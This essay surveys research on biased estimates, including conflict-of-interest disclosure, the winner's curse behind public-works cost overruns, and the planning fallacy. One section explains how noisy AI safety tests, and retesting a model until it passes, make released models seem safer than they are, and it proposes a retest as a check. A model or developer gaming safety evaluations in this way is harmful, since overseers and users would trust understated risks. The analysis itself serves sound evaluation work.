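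Claimants gain less from agreeing to stop exaggerating when some readers are naive. In the earlier example, every reader subtracted 3, so each claimant lost 9 points by exaggerating and misled nobody. If half the readers instead believe the reported 13, the average belief is 11.5, and each claimant gets 69 points minus the 9-point penalty. The result is 60, the same as if all claimants were honest. If more than half the readers are naive, claimants as a group score higher by exaggerating than they would by agreeing to stop.

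### Telling readers about the conflict

An obvious remedy is to warn naive readers. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Some of the 147 student participants acted as advisers. They examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. The other students, the estimators, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and estimated the jar's value. Estimators earned more when their estimates were accurate. Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high. Only some of the estimators whose advisers had this conflict of interest received a note about it. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives these averages.

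| | No conflict | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Reader's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of reader's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4.00, but the gap between suggestion and estimate grew by only about $2.70, so the average estimate rose by about $1.30. That rise could have been chance, but the increase in the size of readers' errors probably was not. Readers also tended to undervalue the jars, which held $18.16 on average, so the exaggerated advice happened to bring their average estimate almost exactly to the truth. Those who knew about the conflict did worse because their individual estimates missed by more. The experiment is therefore better evidence that disclosure made readers less accurate than that it biased them upwards.

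A second experiment, with 261 people and four houses in Pittsburgh, avoided this problem because participants could judge house prices better. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000, those with an undisclosed conflict $236,000, and those who had to disclose it $255,000. Readers now discounted significantly and in the right direction, but they still earned less when they knew about the conflict than when they didn't.

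*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examines why advisers exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. One reason is that they are making up for the discount they expect. Another is that disclosure eases their consciences, since the reader has had fair warning. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports stronger evidence for the second. Participants thought it less unethical to mislead someone after a disclosure, but the prospect of a discount made a smaller group of advisers hold back, because they feared readers would ignore an obvious exaggeration.

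Warnings can also fail because people find it hard to disregard a number they have seen. In another experiment Cain describes, 112 students answered questions such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50 percent too high or too low. Telling them that the person who suggested it was trying to push their answers up, or down, made no detectable difference. Readers may even feel obliged to follow advice they distrust. In an experiment with prizes decided by dice, 52 percent of people followed the bad recommendation of an adviser with a conflict of interest when they didn't know about the conflict, and 81 percent followed it when the adviser disclosed the conflict. Disclosure made them trust the advice less, but rejecting it would have implied that the adviser was corrupt. The effect was much weaker when they learned of the conflict privately from someone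 else.

Later results are more mixed. Loewenstein and colleagues cite experiments in which disclosure worked better when readers could punish biased advisers or had many rounds of feedback. A second opinion from an unconflicted adviser also helped, but only if it arrived at the same time as the conflicted advice, that advice was clearly biased, and readers knew which adviser had the conflict. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy gave advisers in a coin-jar experiment reputations to protect, and concluded that compulsory disclosure can make bias worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. But competition didn't have that effect among stock analysts. Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that underwriters' analysts were more biased about stocks that more analysts covered.

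Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, accept that the experimental results conflict. They argue that disclosure works mainly in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. The objection is fair, since patients and investors rarely know when an adviser is doing this, but Cain is defending his own earlier work.

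### What subtraction leaves behind

Even a reader who knows exactly how much claimants exaggerate on average can correct only the average error. Suppose half of all claimants exaggerate by 1 and half by 5. Subtracting 3 from every claim reduces the mean squared error from 13 to 4, but the first group's claims are then 2 too low and the second group's 2 too high.

Subtracting the same amount from every claim also leaves their order unchanged. Suppose one claimant exaggerates a true figure of 10 by 1, and another exaggerates a true figure of 9 by 5. They report 11 and 14. A reader who subtracts the average exaggeration of 3 from each gets 8 and 11. The average of the two is now correct, but a reader who chooses the claimant with the higher figure will choose the wrong one. How often this happens depends on how much exaggeration varies between claimants. The order of stock analysts' recommendations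 still seems to be useful, since Malmendier and Shanthikumar cite work in which investors could profit by buying the most highly recommended stocks and betting against the least recommended.

Readers who know that exaggeration varies can give every claim less weight, which, unlike subtraction, reduces the incentive to exaggerate. If readers move their beliefs by only half a point for each point claimed, b is in effect halved and the exaggeration falls from 3 to 1.5. But they then also give half as much weight to honest differences between claimants. It is better to discount each group by its own average, as large investors did with underwriters' analysts, but readers can do this only if something visible identifies who exaggerates more.

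Discounting also requires someone to have measured the bias. Governments that add official uplifts to cost estimates can base them on recorded overruns, but readers without such records have to guess. Cain points out that they would need to know, among other things, how tempting the adviser finds the reward and how much the adviser cares about professional standards. Most people also think of bias as deliberate corruption, so they underestimate how wrong a sincere adviser can be. Readers who subtract 5 from a claim exaggerated by 3 will be 2 too low, and they can discover the error only by comparing claims with outcomes.

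### Forecasts that change the outcome

Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu show in *Forecasting with Feedback* (2024) that even a forecaster who cares only about accuracy may do best with a biased forecast if someone will act on it and so change the outcome.

Suppose inflation will be 6 percent if the central bank does nothing, and the bank's target is 2 percent. Its staff think the bank is equally likely to ignore their forecast or to reduce inflation by the full gap between the forecast and the target. If they forecast 4.67, inflation will be either 6 or 3.33. These average 4.67, so the forecast is unbiased, and its mean squared error is 1.78. If they forecast 4.4 instead, the bank will do less if it acts, and inflation will be either 6 or 3.6. These average 4.8, so the forecast is 0.4 too low, but its mean squared error is only 1.6. The error falls because the lower forecast brings the two possible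 outcomes closer together, which reduces the error by more than the bias adds.

The explanation works only if the forecast affects the outcome and the forecaster is unsure how strongly the decision maker will react. If the staff could predict the reaction, they could allow for it fully, and the best forecast would be unbiased. If nobody acted on the forecast, uncertainty about policy would add noise but no bias. The bank in this example follows a simple rule, but Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu find the same kind of bias when the decision maker understands the forecaster's strategy and can infer what the forecaster knows.

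In Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu's model, the forecast always errs towards the target, so it is too low when inflation is heading above the target and too high when it is heading below. This could explain why the errors in the Federal Reserve staff's inflation forecasts changed direction between the 1970s and the 2010s. They do not claim that this is the only explanation, and the Fed may instead have changed its mind about which kind of error was worse.

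The theory can't explain a bias in rain forecasts, because they don't affect the weather. But it could explain one in sales forecasts, where the bias would look much like ordinary optimism. If sales are heading below target and managers may or may not respond with discounts, the most accurate forecast is somewhat too high. If sales are on course to beat the target, managers have nothing to correct and this bias should disappear, but a forecaster whom the company rewards for high numbers would still forecast too high.

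## Selection that makes honest estimates look biased

A forecast can also affect which outcomes people see. Track records for roads and railways cover only projects that were built, and governments often build a project because its cost estimate looks good. An estimate that happens to be too low is therefore more likely to enter the record than one that is too high. The record can then look biased even if every estimator was honest and nobody rewarded low figures. Researchers have argued for years about whether this kind of selection or deliberate lying explains the high cost of public works.

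### The case for lying

*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared estimated and final construction costs, adjusted for inflation, for 258 transport projects in 20 countries. Each estimate was the one decision makers had when they decided to build. Final costs were higher than the estimate in 86 percent of projects. The average overrun was 28 percent across all projects, 45 percent for rail, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 percent for roads.

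*How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2005) compares forecast and actual traffic for 27 rail and 183 road projects. On average, rail lines carried 51 percent fewer passengers than forecast in their first year, or 40 percent fewer if two unusual German lines are included. Road traffic was 9.5 percent higher than forecast on average, although half of the road forecasts were off by more than 20 percent in either direction. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014) calculates that a rail line with the average errors in both cost and passenger numbers would cost about three times as much per passenger as its planners had promised.

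In the 2002 paper, Flyvbjerg and colleagues argued by elimination. If poor data or the difficulty of prediction were the cause, some estimates should be too high and others too low, and the errors should shrink as methods improve, but overruns were as large as they had been 70 years earlier. Optimism among planners could explain why costs were underestimated, but the researchers doubted that a whole profession would fail to learn from experience for so long. That left economic and political motives, since a low estimate helps a project win approval and its promoters rarely suffer when the real cost comes out. The researchers conclude in the abstract that lying is the best explanation, though they add in the text that this is not final proof.

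There is also some direct evidence of deliberate slanting. The planning scholar Martin Wachs interviewed American officials, consultants and planners in the 1980s, and many told him that they had "cooked" forecasts to please their superiors. One planner had repeatedly lowered the cost figures and raised the passenger figures for a local politician who wanted a federal grant. When the project disappointed, the politician told the press that the staff had made a mistake. Wachs acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial. In the traffic study, deliberate slanting was the second most common reason given for errors in rail forecasts, but it was not a main reason for errors in road forecasts. The data do not separate reasons given by project managers from those given by researchers, so we cannot tell how many were confessions.

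### The attack on the overrun figures

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, rejected both the figures and the accusation. The trade journalist Andrew Forster quotes their paper at length in *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns* (2018). They argued that 258 projects built between 1910 and 1998, under different laws and with different technology, could not represent transport projects in general. They also objected to the baseline, because no international standard sets how detailed an estimate must be when a government decides to build, so some of the overruns may only reflect comparisons with rough early figures. They called "error or lie" a false choice, because projects also change as engineers work out the design. They also complained that nobody had examined the estimators' motives.

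Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) replied in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* that the 2002 paper had itself described its sample as unrepresentative. They thought true overruns were probably larger, because managers of badly run projects are less likely to release their data. In an earlier study by Love of 58 Australian projects, 55 went over budget. The critics had also cited an Australian report in which only 34 percent of projects went over budget. According to the reply, that report counted early overruns as zero for the 68 percent of projects with missing early data, and excluded 56 of the 542 projects in its main dataset as outliers.

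The reply is persuasive on the baseline. The budget in the signed contract is the right baseline for judging a contractor, but the estimate at the time of the decision shows whether the people deciding were well informed. Flyvbjerg and colleagues accepted that designs change, but said planners know this and still allow too little for it.

Their defence of inferring bias from the errors is much weaker. They repeated that honest errors would be close to random, and that a test had ruled this out with overwhelming statistical significance. But the test shows only that errors are lopsided among projects that went ahead, which could be true even if errors among all the proposals were not. A larger sample of completed projects doesn't solve this, because governments selected those projects too.

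In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021) use a sample that had grown to 2,062 public investments, with average cost overruns ranging from 24 percent for roads to 85 percent for dams. They accept that if only policies that look favourable on paper go ahead, the record will be skewed "even if the estimations themselves are honest and balanced." They still conclude that the estimates are biased, and they now name optimism as the root cause unless the planners misled people on purpose, although the 2002 paper had rejected optimism as the main cause.

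The critics also kept their position. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking 'fake news' in a post truth era*, attributed the evidence for the planning fallacy (people's tendency to plan as if things will go unusually well) to flawed methods. *Rethinking the Study of Cost Overruns*, a review published in June 2026, still found significant disagreement about the root causes of overruns.

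### How honest estimates produce overruns

Suppose four roads would each cost 100, and honest estimators put them at 80, 95, 105 and 120. The estimates average 100, so they are unbiased. A government that can afford two roads picks those at 80 and 95, expects to pay 175 and ends up paying 200, an overrun of 14 percent. If it builds only the road with the lowest estimate, the overrun is 25 percent. The estimates of 105 and 120 were too high, but nobody discovers this because those roads are not built.

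This is the winner's curse, the average disappointment that follows when people choose options because noisy estimates made them look good. The name comes from auctions for something of uncertain value, where the winner has usually overestimated it. *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) proves that the same thing happens with public works under very general conditions.

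In the model, each proposed project has a true payoff X, which nobody can observe until the project is built, and a predicted payoff Y. The prediction contains random noise but is right on average across all proposals. A project goes ahead if its prediction, combined with unrelated influences such as local politics, passes a threshold. The prediction only needs to have some effect on the decision.

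Among projects with the same true payoff, those with favourable noise are more likely to pass, so the noise among the projects that pass is favourable on average. Their predictions therefore exceed their payoffs on average, although this was not true of the proposals as a whole. The average disappointment grows with a higher threshold, because a project of any given quality needs more favourable noise to pass. It disappears if the threshold is so low that everything passes.

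So a government that responds to overruns by demanding a better ratio of benefits to costs will widen the gap between promised and actual results, though it may still be choosing well. Eliasson and Fosgerau also prove that if better projects tend to get better predictions, the chosen projects are better on average than all the proposals, and raising the threshold improves that average further. Adding the same percentage to every cost estimate would make the total budget more realistic but not change how the projects rank.

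### The size of the effect

We can calculate the disappointment exactly if true values and noise both follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. Suppose they are independent, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each estimate is the true value plus noise. The variances add up to 2, so the estimates have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

Suppose we choose every option whose estimate is at least one of these standard deviations above the mean, which is about 16 percent of them. On a bell curve, values more than k standard deviations above the mean are on average φ(k)/(1 − Φ(k)) standard deviations above it, where φ(k) is the height of the curve at k and 1 − Φ(k) is the area beyond it. For k = 1 this is 0.242/0.159, or about 1.525, so the average estimate among the chosen options is 1.525 × 1.41, or 2.16.

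True values and noise have the same variance, so on average half of an estimate's distance from the mean is noise. The chosen options have an average estimate of 2.16 but an average true value of 1.08, so their estimates are too high by 1.08 on average.

More generally, if true values have standard deviation v and the noise has standard deviation s, the average overstatement is

s²/√(v² + s²) × φ(k)/(1 − Φ(k)).

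The table gives the result for two amounts of noise, with v equal to 1.

| Threshold, in standard deviations of the estimate | Share chosen | Overstatement when s = 1 | Overstatement when s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 16% | 1.08 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 2% | 1.68 | 0.53 |

Halving the noise removes more than two-thirds of the overstatement. Someone who knew how noisy the estimates were could also correct for the overstatement in advance. When s equals 1, the right correction is to halve every estimate's distance from the mean, which lowers the highest estimates the most.

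Eliasson and Fosgerau estimated the size of the effect using 461 road and rail investments from the shortlist for Sweden's 2010–2021 transport plan. They treated the listed costs and benefits as the true ones, simulated unbiased but noisy estimates of them, and picked the 100 projects with the highest estimated ratio of benefits to costs. When the noise had a standard deviation of 30 percent, the chosen projects cost about 15 percent more than estimated, and their benefits were overestimated by a similar amount. When the standard deviation was 50 percent, both errors were about 30 percent.

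They then made selection stricter by copying the list until it had 4,610 entries and choosing only a tenth of them. With noise of 40 percent, cost overruns reached almost 40 percent. Even so, choosing by estimated ratio gave much better results than choosing at random.

In the first version, noise of a little under 50 percent would produce the average overrun of 28 percent in the 2002 study. The overruns in that study had a standard deviation of 39 percentage points, which suggests that the noise was smaller. To explain the whole average, selection would probably have to be stricter than choosing 100 projects out of 461. That is possible, since many ideas for roads and railways are dropped before anyone publishes an estimate.

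Eliasson and Fosgerau say there is substantial evidence that some promoters lie, but they argue that overruns alone can't prove it.

### When Swedish costs rise

In later data from Sweden, costs rose mostly before the government's go-ahead. *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson 2024) follows 292 investments through the national plans from 2010 to 2022. Their estimated costs rose by almost 60 percent on average between when they first entered the plan and when they were ready to start, but by only 7 percent from the go-ahead to completion. In a partly overlapping set of 276 projects that finished between 2004 and 2022, the average increase after the go-ahead was 4 percent and the median was 1 percent. Eliasson also works for the Swedish Transport Administration, which plans and carries out these projects, but the figures reflect poorly on its early estimates.

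The government can officially stop a project at several points, but when it revises the plan every four years, it usually drops fewer than five investments and often none. The first decision therefore matters most, and it is made when the design is still vague and engineers may not have examined the ground. Eliasson calls this lock-in, meaning that an early decision stands even after the reasons for it have changed.

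The timing fits the selection account well. The government chooses projects when estimates are noisiest, and large increases follow. Little winner's curse remains by the go-ahead, as we would expect given that the estimates are much better by then and the government rejects almost nothing.

But the timing also fits misrepresentation, because someone who wants a railway has the most to gain from a low figure before the project enters the plan. The small increase after the go-ahead suggests that Swedish officials were not deceiving the government at the formal decision. This only partly counts against Flyvbjerg and colleagues, who acknowledge in their 2018 reply that the real decision often comes much earlier than the formal one.

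Eliasson sees little motive for the Transport Administration to lie, because its budget depends on the total grant for infrastructure and not on the estimates for particular projects. Municipalities and businesses that want a project do have a motive. They also have an opportunity, because the government sometimes orders the agency to include a project before anyone has assessed it in detail.

Some of the increase may have a cause other than selection or lying. Costs rose by no more than 20 percent for half of the projects before they were ready to start, and the most common change was close to zero, but costs rose enormously for a minority. Eliasson infers that early estimates give the most likely cost, which is lower than the average when a few projects cost far more than the rest. If a tunnel has a 90 percent chance of costing 100 and a 10 percent chance of costing 300, its most likely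 cost is 100 but its average cost is 120. If an estimator honestly reports the most likely cost of many such tunnels, the estimates will be too low on average, even if the government builds them all.

Projects also grow after they enter the plan. Planners add features, and landowners and municipalities can demand extras in return for their cooperation because they know cancellation is unlikely. In those cases the first estimate may have been right for the original project.

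Lock-in makes the winner's curse worse because it means the decision is based on the noisiest estimate. In the example above, waiting for an estimate with half as much noise would reduce the overstatement from 1.08 to 0.34. Eliasson recommends investigating more projects than the government intends to build and cancelling the worst of them. This would help whether the errors in the early figures come from bad luck, optimism or dishonesty, so Eliasson considers their cause less important than the remedy. The cause still matters to anyone deciding how far to trust the next estimate from the same source.

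### Evidence that could separate selection from lying

Either lying or selection could explain the contrast between rail and road. Flyvbjerg and colleagues point out that rail projects usually compete harder for money, which gives their promoters more reason to exaggerate. But harder competition also means stricter selection, which would increase the errors of honest forecasters. The road figures are more informative. If governments had chosen roads for their high traffic forecasts, traffic should have fallen short of those forecasts on average, and it did not. Selection could still explain the cost overruns on roads if governments chose them mainly for their low cost estimates.

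Eliasson and Fosgerau suggest a test that needs data only on completed projects. If noise adds to or subtracts from the true payoff, selection makes the overestimate largest for the projects that turn out worst, because a poor project needs the largest error in its favor to be selected. Without selection, this pattern would not appear if every promoter exaggerated by the same amount. But promoters of poor projects may exaggerate more because they need to, which would produce the same pattern.

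Better evidence would come from including the projects that governments turn down. An independent estimator could estimate the cost of every proposal on a list, including the rejected ones. If the original estimates matched the independent ones on average across the whole list, selection would be the likely explanation for any overruns. If the original estimates were too low on average, the original estimators were either optimistic or dishonest. Checking only the approved projects would not distinguish between these explanations, because the estimates for approved projects would be too low under all of them.

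Private records could distinguish optimism from dishonesty. A draft budget that is higher than the published one, with no design change to explain the difference, suggests that someone deliberately lowered the figure. Wachs's interviews are evidence of this kind, so they are better evidence of lying than an average overrun, however many projects it covers. A fall in overruns after a reform is harder to interpret. Norway reduced its overruns by having outsiders check early estimates, but such checks can remove honest random errors as well as exaggeration.

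The quality of the chosen projects is another clue to whether the estimates were honest. Flyvbjerg argues that the worst projects get built because they look best on paper, and calls this "survival of the unfittest." Random errors in honest estimates would not normally cause this, since the chosen projects would still be better than average. Exaggeration could, if the promoters of the worst projects exaggerated the most.

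### Releasing an AI model after a noisy test

The same arithmetic applies to safety tests. Suppose an AI developer tests the risk of each candidate model, the test's errors average out to zero, and the developer releases only models that score well below the average risk. With the figures from the normal example, the released models would appear 2.16 units safer than the average candidate but would be only 1.08 units safer on average. The tests would understate their risk even though nobody had skewed a result. The same would be true of models that a developer kept under lighter safeguards because a noisy test had put them below a capability threshold.

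The size of this winner's curse depends on how noisy the test is and how often it changes a decision. There would be none if a company released every model regardless of the test result, but it could be large if the company tested many versions of a model and released the one with the safest score. A test that misses some dangerous ability in every model is a separate problem, because it would understate the risk even without selection.

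Repeating a test until the model passes makes the problem worse. In the same example, a model of exactly average risk has about an 8 percent chance of passing a single test by luck. If the developer allows up to five attempts with independent errors and stops at the first pass, the chance rises to about 34 percent. If the developer runs all five tests and applies the same threshold to their average, the chance falls to less than one in a thousand. If the developer changes the model between attempts, a later pass can reflect a real improvement, but part of the apparent improvement will usually be luck.

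Selection can exaggerate danger too. If researchers test many models and publicise only the most alarming results, those results will overstate the risk on average, and repeat tests of the same models will tend to give milder results.

A developer could measure the effect by retesting released models with a test that was not used to decide whether to release them. If the first test was unbiased and the two tests' errors were independent, the new results in this example would average 1.08 units safer than the typical candidate, instead of 2.16. If they were clearly worse than that, luck in selection would not fully explain the drop.

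## Sincere optimism that experience does not correct

Estimates can also be too optimistic because the people who make them are sincerely mistaken. People can remember missing their past schedules and still expect to meet the next one, although Flyvbjerg and colleagues at first doubted that such optimism could survive decades of experience.

### Inside and outside views

Kahneman and Tversky observed in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977, published as an article in 1979) that scientists and writers underestimate how long their projects will take, even after years of missing their own schedules. They called this the planning fallacy. Buehler, Griffin and Ross define it in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994) as confidence that one's own project will go to plan despite knowing that most similar projects have run late.

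Kahneman and Tversky distinguished two ways of making a prediction, now usually called the inside view and the outside view. Someone taking the inside view estimates how long the steps of the plan should take, while someone taking the outside view looks at how long similar projects took.

The inside view can produce a low estimate even when every part of it is reasonable. Suppose a building will be finished on time only if ten independent things go right, such as deliveries and the weather, and each has a 90 percent chance. The chance that all ten go right is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. A planner who considers them one at a time will find each delay unlikely and may allow for none. Kahneman and Tversky thought that adding a safety margin rarely solves this, because people adjust too little from their original figure. They also suggested that knowing a project in detail makes it seem unique,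 so the people closest to it may be the least inclined to compare it with others.

Kahneman describes his own experience of this in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). In the 1970s, he led a team in Israel that was writing a school textbook on judgement and decision making. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long it would take to give the education ministry a finished draft. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how similar teams had done from the same stage. Fox, whose own estimate was in the same range, recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average.

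Fox had known the base rate (how such projects usually turn out) but had not thought of it while making his own estimate. Even after the others learned it, the team carried on without changing its plans. The book took eight more years, and the ministry never used it.

### Students and their deadlines

Buehler and colleagues tested the planning fallacy in five studies of Canadian students. In the first, students near the end of a year-long thesis predicted that they would hand it in after 33.9 days on average, but they took 55.5. These averages leave out four students who had still not finished two terms later. Fewer than a third finished by the date they had given as their best estimate. The students had also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half met even that date.

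In the second study, students predicted when they would complete tasks of their own choosing, such as writing an essay or mending a bicycle. On average, they expected academic tasks to take 5.8 days and other tasks 5.0, but the tasks took 10.7 and 9.2. The researchers told some students in advance that they would compare the predictions with the results. These students were just as optimistic as the rest, which suggests that they were not simply trying to look efficient. Students were about 70 to 75 percent sure of meeting their predictions, but met them only about 40 percent of the time.

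The third study asked students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. On average, 71 percent of their thoughts were about how they would do the work, 3 percent were about problems that might arise, and 1 percent were about past problems.

The fourth study was designed to make past experience harder to ignore. 123 students had one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour. One group just predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. A third group did this too, then worked out when they would finish the tutorial if they behaved as usual, and described a plausible way that could happen.

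| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by predicted time | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 days |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 days |
| Connected them with this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 days |

Recalling the past made little difference on its own. When students connected it with the present task, their predictions were no longer too optimistic on average, but the errors were as large as before. Some students were now too pessimistic, and their errors offset those of students who were still too optimistic. Buehler and colleagues acknowledge that recalling the past may not be what helped, since imagining any slower course of events might have worked as well.

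A strict outside view would have predicted badly here. The students remembered usually finishing about 1.3 days before a deadline. With deadlines averaging 10.5 days, that implies finishing after 9.2 days, but they took about 6.7. In the fifth study, other students predicted when people from the first group would finish. These observers thought much more about past performance and possible obstacles, but their average prediction of 8.5 days was 1.7 days too late. They were biased in the opposite direction and no more accurate than the people doing the work.

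The students' explanations for being late help show why they learned so little from experience. In the fourth study, students who missed their predictions considered the causes more temporary and more specific to the task than students who met theirs. Someone who blames a delay on a visit from relatives has no reason to expect another delay when no visit is planned. Some of these explanations were probably true, but the study couldn't separate them from excuses.

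*Backward Planning* lists later studies that found the same optimism in personal, academic and work-related tasks. The size of the error varies a lot. In the first four studies by Buehler and colleagues, tasks took 18 to 84 percent longer than predicted when nobody prompted the students to think about the past. Finishing later than predicted may also have had few consequences for these students, since most of those with deadlines still met them.

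### Faulty memories of how long things took

Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie argued instead in 2005 that people do consult their memories, but remember past tasks as shorter than they were. Most people never time their work, so their memory of how long it took is itself an estimate.

If faulty memories cause faulty predictions, people should make similar errors about the past and the future. *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration* (Roy and Christenfeld, 2008) found that they do. Among tasks lasting 1 to 15 minutes, people overestimated those shorter than about two minutes and underestimated longer ones, both when remembering and when predicting. People should also be less prone to underestimate a task they have never done, since they have no faulty memory of it. Students who had never folded an origami rabbit expected to need 20 minutes to fold three, but took only 11.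 Other students, asked after folding three, thought it had taken 10 minutes when it had taken 13.5. These figures are medians.

The remedy would then be to give people measured times. In *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld did this in three experiments, with tasks such as counting paper and writing an essay, and predictions became more accurate in all three. Buehler and colleagues had removed the bias but not improved accuracy, perhaps because their students had only their own recollections.

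Faulty memory can't easily explain the computer tutorial, though. The tutorial took only an hour, so misjudging its length could not have made anyone a day late. The students misjudged when they would get round to it. They remembered finishing past assignments close to the deadline, but still predicted that they would finish this one several days early. The two explanations seem to cover different errors, one about how much work a task involves and the other about when it will be done. McKenzie and colleagues accepted in a later exchange with Griffin and Buehler that memory bias and the planning fallacy can coexist.

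### When ignoring bad news spreads

The students were mostly working alone. In an organisation, colleagues can correct each other's optimism, but they can also reinforce it. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models people who enjoy looking forward to good outcomes and suffer from dreading bad ones. When they all receive bad news, each can either accept it or find a reason to ignore it. Ignoring it preserves hope but leads to worse decisions.

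Suppose a venture is sound with a probability of 90 percent. If everyone works on it, each member gains 10 if it is sound and loses 10 if it is flawed. A tenth of that result comes from the member's own work and the rest from colleagues' work. Working costs each member 0.5. While they wait for the result, members also feel a tenth of whatever gain or loss they expect. Then a warning arrives that the venture is flawed. Bénabou's equations give these totals for one member:

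| | Colleagues face the warning and stop | Colleagues ignore it and carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Member faces the warning | 0 | −9.9 |
| Member ignores it | −0.5 | −9.7 |

If colleagues stop, a member who ignores the warning loses 0.5 in effort and 1 in damage to their own prospects, but gains false hope worth 1. The net loss of 0.5 makes this worse than facing the facts. If colleagues carry on, a member who faces the facts loses 9 through the colleagues' work and 0.9 through dread, a total of 9.9. A member who ignores the warning loses the full 10 and 0.5 in effort, but feels hope worth 0.8 instead of dread, so the net loss is 9.7. The hope is worth less than 1 because members know that their group tends to ignore warnings, so they still allow a 10 percent chance that the venture is flawed.

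The same group can therefore settle into either realism or denial. Either way, each member does what feels best given what the others do, and those in denial believe what they say.

Denial doesn't spread if one person's decision to carry on still benefits everyone else. A sports team with poor prospects still benefits from its members' efforts, so one player's blind confidence makes the truth less painful for the others. Each player may still indulge in wishful thinking, but the others' optimism makes it less tempting. Denial is also less likely to spread when people can leave or their results depend mainly on their own work. If half of the result in the example came from the member's own work, the member would lose 5.5 by facing the warning while colleagues carried on, and 9.7 by ignoring it.

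Sufficiently bad news can also end denial. If each member stood to lose 30 instead of 10 from everyone's work on the flawed venture, a member would do slightly better by facing the warning (−29.7 against −29.9), even if all the others ignored it. But when members' outcomes depend strongly enough on one another, worse news can push a realistic group into denial, because the truth has become harder to bear.

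In the model, beliefs in a hierarchy tend to spread from managers to staff, because managers' mistakes hurt staff more than staff's mistakes hurt managers. Organisations also have a reason to protect dissenters in advance, because once bad news arrives, everyone may prefer to silence the person who brings it.

Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied this kind of belief across a whole firm or market. Most of the supporting evidence comes from case studies and official inquiries, such as those into the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia. Investigators who already know that a project ended in disaster can easily find warnings that people ignored, so these cases can't show how often other groups took similar warnings seriously.

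### Telling sincere bias from strategic bias

Strategic bias is the gap between what claimants report and what they believe, and sincere error is the gap between what they believe and what happens. Suppose an analyst expects a company to earn 200 cents a share but reports 205, and the company earns 195. Half of the 10-cent error is strategic and half is sincere. A heavier penalty for inaccuracy would shrink the strategic half, but the analyst would still expect 200.

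We can therefore look for situations in which claimants have nothing to gain from a slanted answer. Kahneman's team members wrote down their estimates separately, before any discussion, and no outsider would see them. The estimates were still far too optimistic, so the optimism was probably sincere. Anonymous estimates within a company could provide a similar test. If they were much more pessimistic than the published figure, that would suggest the published figure was a strategic misrepresentation.

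How people invest their own money is further evidence of whether their optimism is sincere. Bénabou cites work by Cheng and colleagues on the American housing bubble, which compared managers who packaged mortgages into securities with property lawyers and with analysts who covered other industries. The mortgage managers were more likely to buy a house at the peak and slower to sell as prices fell. If they had privately expected a crash, they would probably have done the opposite. Employees of the energy company Enron held on average 58 percent of their pension portfolios in its shares, and most never sold, though they could have at almost any time before it collapsed. But inertia or loyalty could also explain why they kept the shares. People who resign from well-paid jobs also give up income by choice, although departures from AI companies, like any others, can have several causes.

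The most direct test of whether optimism is sincere is to pay people for accuracy. Bénabou describes two experiments in which participants received information about how they ranked in intelligence or, in one of them, attractiveness, and earned the most by reporting their true beliefs. They still adjusted their beliefs too little after bad news, but made this error much less, or not at all, after good news. This difference disappeared when the ranks were assigned at random and had nothing to do with the participants. In an experiment by Mayraz that Bénabou also cites, people who would gain from a high price predicted higher prices than people who would gain from a low one, even though both groups earned money for accuracy. American football supporters, who could also earn money for accuracy, overrated their own team throughout a 17-week season and were no more realistic by the end.

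According to *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy*, paying people for accurate predictions reduced the planning fallacy in earlier experiments, while paying them to finish quickly made it worse. But less optimism doesn't always mean more accuracy. In one experiment, people could earn $2 for predicting their time on a task to within a minute, or $4 for getting within 30 seconds. They predicted longer times than an unpaid group, and their predictions were less accurate.

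A bias that persists when people are paid for accuracy is probably at least partly sincere, provided the payment outweighs any other reward. Even if payment shrinks the bias, it may have been sincere. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* proposes that people believe their optimistic predictions because expecting an easy task is pleasant and planning badly usually does little harm. Under this theory, raising the stakes makes their beliefs more realistic. Payment can also encourage an honest person to look up past records.

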